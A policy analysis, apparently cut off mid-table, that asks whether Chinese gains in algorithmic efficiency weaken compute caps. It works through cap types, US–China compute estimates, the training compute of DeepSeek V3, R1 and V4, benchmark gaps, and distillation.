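# Whether Algorithmic Efficiency Makes Compute Caps Less Binding on a Compute-Poor AI Power

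## What a compute cap is and which side it binds

Compute is the computation used to build or run an AI system and, by extension, the chips that supply it. A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on compute. It may apply to a single training run, a company's research or a country's whole stock of chips.

American companies hold several times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which makes the United States compute-rich and China compute-poor. In the winter of 2024–25 the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that it had trained cheaply. In response, some commentators argued that if Chinese developers get more capability from each unit of compute, a cap holding both countries to the same amount would set the United States back more than China, and might even put China ahead. The argument began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam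 Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for pacing, or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible.

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, is measured by its total FLOP, usually written as a power of ten. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second. At a sustained 40 per cent of that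 rate, a thousand H100s take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a million can perform 10^27 in the same time.

Besides training, developers use compute for experiments, which are smaller runs that test ideas before a large one, and for inference, which is running a finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of the company's R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

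### Three kinds of cap

The simplest cap limits the total FLOP of one training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight schemes for international AI agreements, found that only four specify a threshold, and that their outright prohibitions start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four also limit hardware speed, one to 10^19 FLOP/s and the other to 10^20, which sets a minimum time for a run of a given size. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take a little over three years of continuous computation at 10^19 FLOP/s and about four months at 10^20.

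A cap on research compute limits the total compute a developer uses for training and experiments, while inference for customers continues. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives this as the main example of pacing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a detailed version in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Companies would have to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group wrote the scheme for American companies but thinks something broadly similar would suit an international agreement.

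The bluntest option is a cap on the stock of chips, however they are used. It limits inference as well as research, so it sacrifices the most products and revenue. But inspectors only need to count the chips, not find out what each one is used for. The draft treaty would also have inspectors locate existing chips and track new production, but to check compliance with its limit on training.

### Binding and effective compute

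A cap binds a party if that party would use more compute without it. Otherwise, the cap is slack. A country that cannot get enough chips to reach the cap gives up nothing by agreeing to it.

Capability depends on more than the quantity of chips. It also depends on compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI, in a primer on progress in AI software, multiplies the two to get effective compute:

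E = A × C

Here C is physical compute and A is efficiency relative to some baseline. If better methods or data let a developer use 1 unit of compute to get a result that used to take 3, A has risen from 1 to 3. A cap limits C but not A, which is why the efficiency of Chinese labs matters here.

### Nine units against one

The argument from DeepSeek conflates three claims: that a cap above the amount of compute China has binds only the United States, that at equal compute the more efficient side leads, and that rising efficiency loosens a fixed cap for everyone. A simple example can separate them. In it, the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, which is close to recent estimates, and r is China's compute efficiency divided by America's. If r is 2, Chinese developers get twice as much from each unit as American developers do. Both countries accept the same cap, and each uses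 as much compute as its stock and the cap allow.

| Common cap | US uses | China uses | China leads if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For any cap between 1 and 9 units, the r that China has to exceed is simply the cap.

Under the cap of 3, the United States switches off two-thirds of its compute and China switches off none, whether r is 5, 1 or one-half, because efficiency doesn't affect who must turn chips off. The cap also narrows the gap whichever side is more efficient. With r at one-half, China's effective compute rises from one-eighteenth of America's to one-sixth. So an American negotiator who objects that such a cap burdens the United States more is right regardless of Chinese efficiency, and would have been right before DeepSeek existed.

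Efficiency determines who is ahead once the cap is in force. At a cap of 1, equal to China's own stock, both sides run the same amount of compute, so the more efficient one leads. At a cap of 3, China would have to be more than three times as efficient to lead. A modest Chinese advantage, such as an r of 1.5, changes the order only if the cap is below 1.5. If r is below 1, the United States leads in every row of the table. The arithmetic doesn't establish which side is more efficient. Scarcity gives Chinese labs a reason to economise, but only evidence from actual models can show whether they have succeeded.

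A cap below 1 unit binds China too. At 0.5 units, the United States gives up 94 per cent of its compute and China gives up half, whatever the value of r. But the more efficient China is, the more effective compute it loses with each chip it switches off, which gives it a reason to resist a tight cap.

A fixed cap limits capability less as algorithms improve. Suppose the cap stays at 3 while methods everywhere become three times as good. The United States then has 9 effective units under the cap, as much as its whole uncapped stock gave it at the start. China's effective compute also triples, so the ratio between them stays the same. The cap still binds in the strict sense, since American companies would use more chips if they could, but the parties would have to cut it from 3 to 1 to limit capability as much as it did at first. Most estimates put the yearly gain from better software at several-fold,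 so a cap fixed in a treaty would soon allow much more capability than it did when it was set.

Under a cap of 3 units, the United States can raise its effective compute only through better methods, while China can also keep acquiring chips until it has 3 units. At that point the two have equal compute, even if no one has tightened the cap.

All of this assumes an absolute limit, the same number of units for each country. A limit set as a share of each country's compute would keep the ratio at 9 to 1. If each country may put 5 per cent of its compute into making models more capable, as under the AI Futures Project's minimums, the United States has 0.45 units and China has 0.05, so China again needs an r above 9 to lead. A percentage cap binds both sides but preserves America's relative advantage, which presumably makes China less willing to accept it.

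### What the example leaves out

The example treats each country's compute as a single pool, but a cap on training runs does not limit that total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, though it cannot make as many products or experiment as freely. Even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors.

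Whether a per-run cap binds China therefore depends on the largest run a Chinese lab would attempt, and China's total compute is a poor guide to that. A thousand H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a limit at that level would bind any serious lab in either country. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes a million H100s. At the end of 2025, the biggest American developers each had somewhat more than a million across all uses, and probably no single Chinese company did. The published proposals thus range from limits that would bind both sides to limits that only the American side was near, given those chip stocks.

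The United States would also keep its advantage in any use of compute that a cap doesn't limit. Under a per-run limit, it could do more runs of the permitted size, more experiments and more inference than China. Under a limit on research compute, it could use more compute for deployment. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and an American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI systems (8.5 units against 0.5 in the example).

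The value of r can also change over time. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute, so an advantage in compute gradually becomes an advantage in efficiency. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because research parallelises imperfectly. These figures are close to a square-root rule, in which four times the compute gives twice the speed. A cap that covers experiments removes this source of American gains, but a cap on single runs does not. Copying moves r towards 1, whether a lab adopts a rival's methods or trains on the outputs of the rival's models.

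The cap itself may change r. In the formula for effective compute, an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small runs and large ones. Epoch AI warns that this is oversimplified, since some improvements save a larger proportion as runs grow. If America's edge comes from such improvements, a cap that forces its labs to work at a smaller scale would shrink the edge as well as the compute.

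### How large the gap is

The 9 to 1 ratio comes from Parrack in October 2026. Two weeks later, Dan Wang wrote in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute. A RAND commentary from spring 2025 put the United States at 77 per cent of total capacity and China at 12 per cent, or 6.4 to 1, although it elsewhere gives the ratio as roughly ten to one. Other estimates fall well outside this range, mostly because they count different things.

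CSIS projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, a lead of only three to one. This count treats all chips as equal, and CSIS says the gap in computing power is larger because American chips are faster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, converts 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules, into just 224,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H100 on paper, and Nvidia's B200, which the company shipped in large quantities in 2025, counts as about 2.5. The conversion is biased against the H20, which has unusually fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at inference.

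The gap is much wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70 per cent. That is a ratio of nearly 14 to 1, before counting other American owners. But the Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate to the Chinese share lowers the ratio to 7 or 8 to 1.

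ChinaTalk also adds about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese customers use through the cloud, much of it in Southeast Asia, for a total of 2.8 million. That is more than an eighth of the world total of nearly 20 million. A colleague independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models. The five American companies hold about five times that amount.

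Rented chips would complicate any cap on national totals, because the parties would have to agree which country's limit they count against. ChinaTalk's largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves both ByteDance and Oracle. It might count against China's limit because the user is Chinese, America's because the owner is American, or Malaysia's because the cluster is located there.

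When a cap binds only the United States, whether China can lead depends on how the cap compares with China's stock, not on how much compute America would have without the cap. The estimate of China's total therefore matters most. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for that total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Under a common cap of 5 million, China would have to be about 2.8 times as efficient as the United States to lead if the low figure is right, but only about 4 per cent more efficient if the high one is.

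How each country divides its compute also matters. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's total for all of China is larger than any of these. CSIS expects Beijing to concentrate chips so that at least one Chinese lab can stay near the frontier. If Beijing could put most of the national stock behind one lab while American companies kept theirs separate, that lab would have more compute than any American rival. This is an extreme case, because it would leave the rest of China's AI industry with little compute, and much of the rented capacity may be unsuitable for large training runs. Individual Chinese developers are currently far behind on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025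 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Yearly production is more lopsided than any of these stocks. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 American production will equal about 6.9 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. That ratio omits China's other chipmakers and everything China imports, smuggles or rents, so the gap between the two countries' stocks will grow much more slowly than it implies. But it suggests that a cap set well above China's present stock might not bind China for years, unless foreign chips make up the difference.

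## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: capability per unit of training compute

The dispute over Chinese efficiency began with two DeepSeek models. V3, a general language model, came out in December 2024, and R1, a version of V3 with extra training in reasoning, followed a month later. DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to work out its training compute. The leading American companies keep that information secret for their best models, so V3 is a natural starting point for estimating r, China's compute efficiency divided by America's.

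### The training runs

According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, a word or part of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Pre-training, the main stage, took just under two months. Including two short later stages, training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

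The number of active parameters and the number of tokens are enough to estimate the FLOP. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its true costs. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) checked the reported chip-hours against the total training compute and found that the chips must have averaged only about 23 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed. That rate is low, so the reported chip-hours are, if anything, more than one would expect for that amount of compute.

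The usual American comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3 and documented in detail. It uses all 405 billion parameters for every token and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times as much as V3. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts Llama's final training run at 30.84 million H100 hours, 11 times V3's total GPU hours. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, V3 outperformed every other open model (one that anyone can download) and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

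The two ratios are so similar that a chip in DeepSeek's cluster must have done about as much useful arithmetic per hour as one in Meta's. V3 therefore cost less to train because it needed fewer operations.

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimated that the main round took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 8,000 steps, each with 64 attempts at 1,024 questions and about 4,000 tokens per attempt. Adding V3's pre-training brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch guessed the number of questions per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and its estimate was probably too high. A later summary, *DeepSeek R1*, lists only 147,000 H800 hours for everything that turned V3 into R1, about 5 per cent of the hours used to train V3. If those hours involved as much computation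 per hour as V3's training, R1's total would be nearer 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. But OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so their similar scores don't show which model achieved more capability per FLOP. The Llama comparison is better evidence because both developers published training compute figures.

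### How the techniques save compute or memory

Mixture of experts explains nearly the whole difference from Llama. A language model is a stack of layers, and in most of V3's layers DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 small ones, called experts. Every token goes through one shared expert and eight of the other 256, which a quick routing calculation picks. V3 can store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many.

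This design requires a lot of memory and communication. The chips must hold all 671 billion parameters, and tokens have to travel between experts on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic had used the slower links between servers, it could have taken longer than the entire 55-day run. DeepSeek scheduled transfers to overlap with calculation and sent each token to at most four servers. It also had to keep the router from overloading a few experts and leaving the chips that held the others idle. Developers usually penalise uneven routing during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection after every training step, lowering it for overloaded experts.

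Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when the model is running. To write each new token, a model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In a long conversation these take up much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed, which requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that in V3 the arithmetic for processing earlier tokens equals the arithmetic for the parameters at about 5,000 tokens of text, compared with 50,000 in the smaller Llama 3 70B. The technique therefore does little to explain V3's low training FLOP, although earlier DeepSeek experiments suggested that it also improved the model's quality.

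DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and reduces memory use. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force crude rounding on all the values that share its scale. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up results at higher precision and avoided 8-bit numbers in the most sensitive parts of the model. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

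An 8-bit operation still counts as one FLOP, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic would let a developer under a FLOP cap finish sooner but not do more arithmetic. If the cap were on chips instead, the switch could allow up to twice as much. V3 seems to have lost much of this potential gain to communication between chips, since each of its chips did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's did.

The last technique, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The more common method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will do, so that training can reward answers that beat the prediction. GRPO dispenses with the second model. The main model answers the same question many times, and the group's average score takes the place of the prediction:

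advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 16 of 64 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. Calculating advantages from the group's own scores saves the memory and arithmetic that the second model would have used. The saving had little effect on R1's total training compute, because reinforcement learning was such a small part of it.

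### What the $5.6 million left out

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes how the $5.6 million figure challenged assumptions about the cost of frontier AI and, together with R1's low prices, caused technology shares to plunge. DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only V3's official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Bank of America called the figure misleading for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The figure also excludes salaries.

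The headline figure may well leave out more compute than it includes. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of R&D compute at MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), as they did at OpenAI. The fair comparison for V3's final run is therefore another final run, such as Llama's, which would have cost about $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Many people instead compared V3's final run with the billions that an American company spends on everything.

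V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the figure to compare with a cap on single training runs. A cap on research compute would also count DeepSeek's experiments, and the $5.6 million figure doesn't show how large those were.

Prices were an even worse measure of efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to profit margins, which were thin at DeepSeek and large at OpenAI.

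### Amodei's reply, adjusted for date

In late January 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) that V3 was roughly where an industry-wide trend would have put it. He estimated that developers' efficiency improvements together cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year. V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older and cost a good deal less, but the difference was far smaller than headlines claimed. Amodei also thought V3 was somewhat weaker than those models, by an amount equivalent to a twofold difference in compute. A Chinese model that cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier would therefore have been on trend, with a factor of four from the year's efficiency gains and a factor of two from the lower quality.

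Amodei's argument relies on catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. The argument can be tested by estimating how much of V3's compute saving this yearly fall explains.

V3 was a real advance on Llama 3.1 405B, the best open American model. It used less than an eleventh as much training compute, and the five months between the two models explain little of that difference. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute required fourfold a year, five months would reduce it by a factor of 1.8, leaving a factor of more than six unexplained. Even if the trend were tenfold a year, a factor of four would remain.

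Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Amodei's company, is a harder test. Amodei wrote that it cost "a few $10M's to train", in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a forum discussion of the essay. If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3. Seven to ten months of catch-up progress account for a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. That leaves a factor of 1.1 to 3.2, or 0.6 to 1.6 if Amodei was right about V3's lower quality. So V3 might have been anywhere from slightly less efficient than the trend to moderately more efficient.

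Outsiders can't verify Sonnet's cost, and Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek, because he ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But Epoch AI's assessment was even harsher, with a best guess that DeepSeek trailed the leading American labs in software efficiency by about six months. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, that lag corresponds to an r of one-half.

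So in early 2025, r was above 6 if Meta represented the United States and probably between 0.5 and 3 if Anthropic or OpenAI did. This helps explain why informed people disagreed so sharply. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* called V3 extremely good per FLOP compared with peer models, but such comparisons require published figures, which the most efficient American models probably lack. The relevant comparison for a cap is with the strongest American lab, because that is the lab a Chinese one would have to overtake.

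### Did scarcity find savings that others had missed?

The opposing view is that the chip shortage led to DeepSeek's efficiency. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that export controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who can't get more chips find better ways to use the ones they have. Kyle Chan similarly told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited access to chips and capital had led Chinese labs to concentrate on efficiency.

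V3 supports part of this. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level code for the H800, reserved some of each chip's processing units for moving data, and designed token routing around the speed of the links between chips. An American lab with ordinary H100s would have gained less from this work, so it had less reason to do it. A method that makes up for slow links mostly recovers efficiency lost to the export controls, so it doesn't necessarily put its inventor ahead of a lab with faster links.

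The largest saving, from the mixture-of-experts design, didn't originate in scarcity. DeepSeek built on earlier work, much of it from Google, and contributed smaller experts and the new way of balancing them. It invented latent attention and GRPO, and said it was the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. Graphcore's *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports* credits excellent engineering and incremental improvements, which seems about right. Scarcity probably did lead DeepSeek to savings that no one had published. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had missed them, because those companies disclose little about how they train their models.

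### DeepSeek's later models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's next generation, gives enough detail to repeat the calculation. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That makes 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a 2025 successor to V3, on most benchmarks. These totals cover only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that followed.

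DeepSeek has thus become more efficient while also using more compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on its September 2026 model, describes the model as a starting point for further scaling. A tight cap on training runs would constrain a lab that plans to keep scaling, however efficient it was.

DeepSeek said V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated the gap at about eight months and judged V4-Pro similar to OpenAI's GPT-5. V4-Pro had looked about as good as two-month-old models on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, and an unpublished set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

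| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% | not scored |

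V4-Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the three public tests, but 16 and 17 points behind on the held-out tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, has almost the same profile in software, with 73 per cent on the public test and 41 per cent on the held-out one, so the gap doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained on the public tests or on very similar material. The public tests may have become too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one. Whatever the cause, they made V4-Pro look closer to the frontier than it was, and a per-FLOP comparison based on them would overstate r.

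CAISI found a similar discrepancy with another Chinese model. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI considered GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August 2026 and reported that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on a test of computer use through typed commands. *DeepSeek V4 Pro新版本更新，官方跑分亮眼但第三方评测不及预期* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, found that independent scores were far lower. It also noted that DeepSeek had achieved some of V4-Flash's high scores by running the model with its own agent software, so those scores did not measure the model alone.

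DeepSeek's advantage is easier to see in price. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar quality and price, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with differences ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported that early outside tests of V4.1-Flash also pointed to good value for money more than a clear lead in capability. But value for the customer depends on margins as well as efficiency, as R1's price showed, and neither comparison measures training FLOP.

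### Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, has come closer to the frontier with its Kimi models. Kimi K3, from July 2026, was still well behind in hacking, according to *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20.

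Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better on a general index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that it had scored 55 with the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. This is the best evidence so far that a Chinese lab can nearly match the American frontier, but it is little help in judging compute efficiency. K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3, and Moonshot improved it with substantially more compute for reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model also generated 150 million tokens during the tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so part of its score may come from compute used when the model runs. K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters isn't enough for a comparison with V3, because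 training FLOP depends on how many parameters are active.

The evidence on Alibaba's Qwen models concerns memory. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* credits Alibaba with pioneering the use of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers in Qwen, which can halve the memory a model needs without hurting its performance. This helps a company with few chips serve more customers, but it doesn't show how much compute Qwen's training took or how that compares with the compute used to train an equally capable American model.

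### Is there a lasting advantage?

The record doesn't show a lasting Chinese advantage in capability per FLOP. V3 had a large advantage over Llama but little or none over the best closed American models, and no later Chinese model clearly has one. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Chinese labs have kept up this pace with much less compute, which is impressive. But a lab seven months behind should need less compute, because catch-up progress has in the meantime reduced the amount required to reach the same capability.

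It is unclear whether V4-Pro beat the trend of fourfold efficiency gains a year, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute. CAISI's results suggest that V4-Pro matched GPT-5 about eight months later. On that trend, the compute needed should have fallen by a factor of 2.5 in that time. V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it beat the trend only if GPT-5 used more than about 2.4 × 10^25. Counting the compute for V4-Pro's reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out, would raise that threshold.

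Even a favourable answer would not show that DeepSeek could have reached GPT-5's level first with the same compute. A follower knows the goal is achievable and can use methods others have published. It may also train on the leader's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a White House adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models.

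## Distillation and copying: how efficiency gains spread

An efficiency advantage determines who leads under a cap only if the other side can't copy it. Chinese labs learn from American models, and American labs can read what Chinese labs publish. The efficiency ratio r therefore depends partly on what each side learns from the other.

### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better performance each year, which helps the biggest spenders too.

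Their model writes performance as a function of money spent:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the investment in training compute, f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. A cap on FLOP blocks only the gain from cheaper chips, because nobody may perform more operations than the cap allows, however little they cost.

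Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to be able to train one, followed by the company and finally the individual. By then, the large investor can train far more capable models.

In this model, a gap in compute becomes a lag in time. If each side's compute stays constant and both get the same efficiency gains, then

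lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If the leader had nine units of compute to China's one, and algorithmic efficiency rose fourfold each year, China would trail by about 19 months. A common cap of three units would cut the lag to nine or ten months, and a cap of one would eliminate it, even if China had no efficiency advantage.

Chinese models have in fact trailed by about seven months. Several things could explain why the lag is so much shorter than 19 months. The gap between the two countries' largest training runs is smaller than the gap between their total stocks of chips. American compute has also been growing, so the American models that Chinese labs now match came from smaller runs than today's. Chinese labs may also have found better methods or borrowed from the leaders.

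Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency gains don't reach everyone equally. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread only when someone leaks them, changes employer or discovers them independently. But when a company publishes a model's parameters, others can use its capabilities without paying to train it.

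### Inventing, replicating and distilling

Epoch AI examined three ways a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute might keep up: inventing methods faster, replicating the rival's methods, or training on the outputs of the rival's models. If a new method doubles both labs' efficiency, the gap remains tenfold, so a gain narrows the gap only if it helps the compute-poor lab more.

Invention is the only route that could put the poorer lab in front, because the other two need a leader to copy. Scarcity may encourage such a lab to gamble on unusual methods that save a lot of compute, while labs with very large training runs lose more if a gamble fails. But testing ideas also takes compute. The richer labs can also pay for more talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks compute-rich labs probably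 innovate faster. Google and OpenAI developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer, the standard architecture. Their record doesn't prove that compute was the cause, since these companies also had more researchers and an early start, but it gives little support to the idea that scarcity produces more breakthroughs.

Replication can be quick. Academics built RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and used roughly half the compute. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Just knowing that something is possible can help a follower decide where to spend its effort.

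Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need time to train a model with it. If training took three months, the leader would have three more months to advance. Compute-rich labs can also copy compute-poor ones, and researchers move in both directions between them. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps compute-poor labs enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more promising. The company with the strongest model has less to gain from a rival's outputs than the rival has to gain from the leader's. The other two routes mostly lack this asymmetry.

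### How much compute distillation saves

In the clearest public example of distillation, both the teacher and student models are Chinese. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with about 800,000 examples totalling some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the results by the number of parameters each model uses per token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
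|---|---|---|---|---|
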